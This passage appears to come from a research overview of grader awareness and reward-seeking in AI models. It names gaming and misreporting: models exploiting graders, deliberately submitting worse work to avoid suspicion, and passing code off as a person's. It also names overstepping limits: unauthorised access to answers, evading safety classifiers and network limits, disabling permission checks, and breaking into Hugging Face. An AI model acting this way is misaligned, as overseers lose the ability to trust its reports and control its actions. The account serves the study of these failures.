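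Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reported a more careful study in June. It distinguishes nominal awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness. Anthropic again used fifty random tokens per episode, but this time a second Claude model reviewed the flagged tokens alongside a summary of the episode and its training environment. Anthropic studied a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that the final version could differ significantly.

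Anthropic had sorted the study's coding environments by the risk that a model would exploit a language-model grader. Grader awareness and exploitative awareness were both much more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reports that about 24% of episodes in that group showed grader awareness and 6% showed exploitative awareness.

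To check the translations, the researchers built a separate detector. They recorded the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and on versions that added a grader, and took the difference as a direction d. They then scored each sampled activation h by the angle between d and the activation's departure from the average, m:

score = (h − m) · d / (‖h − m‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means that the activation differs from the average in the same direction as the mention of a grader. Within the high-risk group, episodes that the translation tool had marked as grader-aware scored higher than the others. The high-risk group also scored higher than the low-risk group. Sparse autoencoders, a different technique, did not detect grader awareness. The researchers suspect that the concept was too complex for the learned features to capture, or that they misinterpreted those features.

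Both kinds of awareness rose during training in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A program that monitored only the written reasoning also detected an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes, so relying on it alone would have badly understated how common the awareness was.

The researchers then tested whether the awareness had any effect. As the model worked, they weakened the grader-related directions in its activations at every layer, keeping the intervention small enough that the quality of its output barely changed. For comparison, they did the same with a direction taken from two sentences about a train. They counted how often the model described minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions.

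When the researchers suppressed grader awareness, all three habits became less common and graders scored the model's conduct lower. The score fell most when they suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting a language-model judge. This is good evidence that the model's representation of a grader helped it earn reward. The model had apparently learned which behaviors its graders liked and produced them partly because it expected to be graded.

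Anthropic considers these effects mostly superficial. Suppressing the awareness mainly changed how the model presented its work and did not cause an egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. However, the researchers measured other effects less precisely than the three habits. They also did not try strengthening the awareness to see whether the model would exploit its graders more, which they describe as the direct test of whether grader awareness encourages misconduct.

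Grader awareness was low in records of the model's use inside the company, so something about the training environments seems to trigger it. When the researchers made training prompts look more like real requests, the three habits and the reward declined. Grader awareness fell only modestly, so the model must also have been responding to other features of the prompts. Anthropic does not find the results worrying for the model's alignment, but says that too much grader awareness could affect how trained behaviour carries over to real use.

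In April, Anthropic looked for grader awareness that Claude Mythos Preview had not put in writing in its training transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reviews written grader awareness in training data. In separate tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the models best able to control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make methods that rely on reading its reasoning less dependable.

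### Evidence about influence over the grader

The findings on grader awareness don't require a model to know that it can change a grader. A model could switch to double quotes, or announce that it is following instructions, while treating the grader as fixed. Similarly, the office robot could sweep more carefully because it expected a score, without knowing that the score came from the camera on its mast.

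Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether a model knows it can influence the grader, beyond knowing what the grader rewards. Two copies of a model would read the same description of what the grader rewards. The first would also read that the grader runs whatever test file the model leaves behind, and the second that the grader first replaces that file with a clean version. If the first copy edited the file more often, the likely reason would be its belief about its own influence.

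The evidence so far consists mostly of individual cases. In the impossible programming task, o3 reasoned about whether the grader's hidden tests would detect how it had got around the requirements. Højmark and colleagues also report that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or its grading script in up to a third of samples in tests designed to detect reward-seeking. In one case, a model found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it, which changed the verdict without altering the grader.

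Some cases involve a model's influence over what other people or programs can learn. Højmark and colleagues report METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. They also report that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid the suspicion a perfect score might raise. This required anticipating how someone checking the result would react. In another case from Anthropic, Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review.

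Models also sometimes bypass or weaken oversight to complete a task, with no sign that they are seeking a better score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, which Anthropic caught while monitoring its own use of the model. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. In both models, such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task. The models evidently knew how to weaken a control, but monitoring alone can't establish whether they learned this from text, from earlier rewards or by trying things out during the task.

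During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that they seemed to do this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).
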